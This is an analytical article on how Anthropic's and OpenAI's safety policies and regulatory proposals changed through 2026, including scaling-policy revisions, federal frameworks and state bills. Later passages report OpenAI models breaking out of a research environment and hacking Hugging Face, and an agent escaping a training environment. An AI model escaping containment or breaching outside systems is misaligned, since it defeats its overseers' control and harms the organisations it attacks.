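Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, and some of the 2023 rules were guesses. But every change made the policy easier to comply with, and the last one relaxed a standard that the company was about to have to meet.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.1 followed on 2 April with mostly small clarifications. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

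| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past pandemics | Extend those protections to more uses; tell policymakers about the most worrying threats | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against leading state hackers |
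| Commit sabotage inside organisations that rely on it | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it | A strong argument that it will not |
| Automate AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work; pursue ambitious security research; publish the results for outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious staff and the model's own goals |

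Anthropic also commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to paying an outside body to check roughly once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. It will publish goals in a "roadmap", but describes them as "not hard commitments".

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy keeps very little of the 2023 pause. It promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means one that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

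The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay if even one serious rival is careless, the case METR worried about most in 2023. A biological danger alone doesn't trigger a delay either. If Model B showed the warning sign, version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to stop training it until ASL-3 security was ready. Anthropic has had that security since 2025, so the change would make little difference to Model B. It matters more for a model that could help experts create something far deadlier, because Anthropic now only recommends the stronger security that such a model would need. Version 3.1 does add that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

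Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses while others continue, it argues, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it gave up the promise in advance to avoid being bound by it later. It also argues that rigid lists of safeguards for future models have worked badly, so developers should have to argue that a system is safe by whatever means suit that system.

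The new policy is stricter than the old one in two respects. Version 1.0 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Now, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals are creating the same risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish what it has done to encourage regulation, which is a milder form of one condition in METR's escape clause.

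Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, perhaps through national regulation. The company was therefore asking for more regulation while committing to less on its own. It wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and it treats its scaling policy as a voluntary document that can include commitments beyond those the law covers.

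### The proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, together with Amodei's essay.

| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
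| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | Developers of the most capable models; no threshold given | Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Who evaluates? | CAISI, before public release | The developer, and an independent evaluator that regularly reviews its risk reports |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | Yes, under several suggested designs |
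| What if the evaluation is not done? | If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model | A missing evaluation is a violation, which can lead to fines or a ban on new releases |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides those on the same risks | They stay, unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend safeguards if it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model unchanged. OpenAI defends the plan on democratic grounds, saying that elected governments should set the rules and no "single institutional gatekeeper" should control releases. It also says that no one company should decide the pace of AI, which fits poorly with leaving each release decision to the company concerned.

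Khan (2026), who marked up the blueprint in detail for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that at this point "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". She objects most to the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. An automatic extension would avoid this. She also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither would apply for a time. There is not yet an agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, two of the risks that CAISI would have to assess.

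Anthropic's framework would give officials real power over Model B, but perhaps only after it had gone on sale, because the evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which is due every six months. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards, the agency could seek fines, forbid the developer to release further models until it had corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators optional limits on these powers. The agency might have to win in court before using them. It might also have to rely on the developer's and evaluator's findings, so it could not act against a model that worried only its own staff.

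Amodei's essay is firmer than the framework. He wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and writes that officials should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high standards. The framework says "policymakers could" build up to the power to block from a lighter version. Neither document explicitly proposes a licence, and Anthropic's plan is closer to a power of recall. But Anthropic was now clearly asking for the power it had left unspecified in 2023 and helped to narrow in 2024.

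The framework's compute threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic suggested in 2023. It would cover a model of Model A's size if the developer were large enough. The revenue and spending tests would exclude a small company, even if its model were dangerous.

### Why Anthropic asked for transparency first

Amodei explains in the essay why the company had not asked for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but not how the danger would appear or how to test for it. Anthropic therefore concluded that transparency was the right approach "at that time". Companies would disclose their tests and procedures, and legislators could use the evidence to write precise laws once the risks were clearer. In his view, Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, had made the risks clear by 2026.

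Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York in 2025, but it had earlier called for rules that went beyond transparency. In 2023 the company asked for compulsory registration of large training runs, and Amodei asked for tests that models must pass before release. In November 2024 he called for mandatory testing.

The essay also gives two reasons for the delay. One is that nobody knew what a good law would require. The other is that most policymakers would not have accepted one, so transparency "felt like all that was possible". In 2024, however, the legislature considering SB 1047 was offering more than transparency, and Anthropic asked it to remove some of the enforcement. Policymakers' reluctance cannot explain that request, so the first reason must have weighed more that year.

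Amodei's forecast was a reason not to delay legislation. He told senators in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might fill in the missing steps for making a biological weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model gave serious help with making such weapons. A testing law would have needed to pass in about 2024 to be working by then. Amodei now worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic bears a small part of the responsibility for that delay.

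The sequence is still hard to reconcile with the view that companies support only rules that are a long way off. Anthropic asked for stronger government powers as the danger approached and as its own models became the ones officials were most likely to stop. Two days after the essay, the Commerce Department used export controls to do roughly that.

### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei in August 2026 of seeking regulatory capture by frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He called the result a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for models to be approved while China went ahead. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose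 rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors, mostly through exemptions based on revenue, spending or capability. Kahn sides with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

The comparison with restaurants is limited because a restaurant does not need billions of dollars of computing. Exemptions also stop protecting a startup once it reaches the frontier. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's plan, calling its audits and evaluations a "tollbooth". She thinks the effect depends on how high the threshold is and who pays.

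Critics more readily saw self-interest in OpenAI's proposal. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that well-resourced laboratories already did everything on the company's list, so a federal law would cost them little but force smaller firms to build whole compliance departments. CSIS found a similar pattern in the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed. Companies may have gotten the laws they wanted, or legislators may have preferred requirements they knew at least some companies could meet.

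OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill in April 2026 that would have limited when people could sue developers over disasters, such as those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would have protected only developers that published their safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. In 2023 Altman had suggested that courts consider whether a developer had reasonable safeguards, but under the Illinois bill a merely careless developer could have escaped liability for a catastrophe. In its blueprint two months later, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors", though the bill's conditional protection was arguably not one.

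Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of how to regulate their companies. On that view, an executive's call for regulation, even if sincere, can end up replacing actual regulation.

### OpenAI moves back towards binding rules

OpenAI changed its public position again in August 2026, after its models had broken out of a research environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It asked California to add rules to SB 53, including a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model had breached during development. Fortune (2026) noted that the request went against the assumption that companies always want less regulation. A year earlier, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by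 signing a federal or European agreement.

On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before Congress adjourned (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and wrote that any industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. OpenAI's policy documents from autumn 2023 contained no such statement.

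Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported a change in OpenAI's position. The new position reversed the one in Altman's testimony of May 2025 but differed much less from the June blueprint, which already proposed mandatory evaluations and which Lehane recommended as the way forward. Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not ask for a power to block releases. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so they had commercial reasons to want predictable rules and a responsible image.

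The companies still disagreed over a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reported in early September that Anthropic supported this requirement while OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI preferred yearly audits, as in Illinois. Six days later, Lehane listed independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the things OpenAI supported. The two positions are compatible, but Lehane's post gave no indication that OpenAI had objected to the bill.

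Amodei called that month for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate. Altman agreed with the call to slow down. He welcomed a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for one (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*). He also said that scaling policies had focused mainly on releasing finished models and had not covered their development. But the 2023 documents did cover development. Anthropic had promised to pause training, and OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model that rated critical after safeguards.

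Altman told Politico in October that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules applied only to frontier models (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). This is not quite right, because the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also covers large developers whose models are no bigger than GPT-4, and such models were well behind the frontier by 2026. But officials could act against a model only if it posed a serious risk of catastrophe or its developer had neglected the required reports and evaluations. Altman's more substantial disagreement with Anthropic was over whether officials should have that power at all.

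OpenAI held models back that autumn though no law required it to. 虎嗅网 reported that the company had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed an internal alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

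In OpenAI's latest proposal, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, asked all the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to particular dangerous abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that did not.
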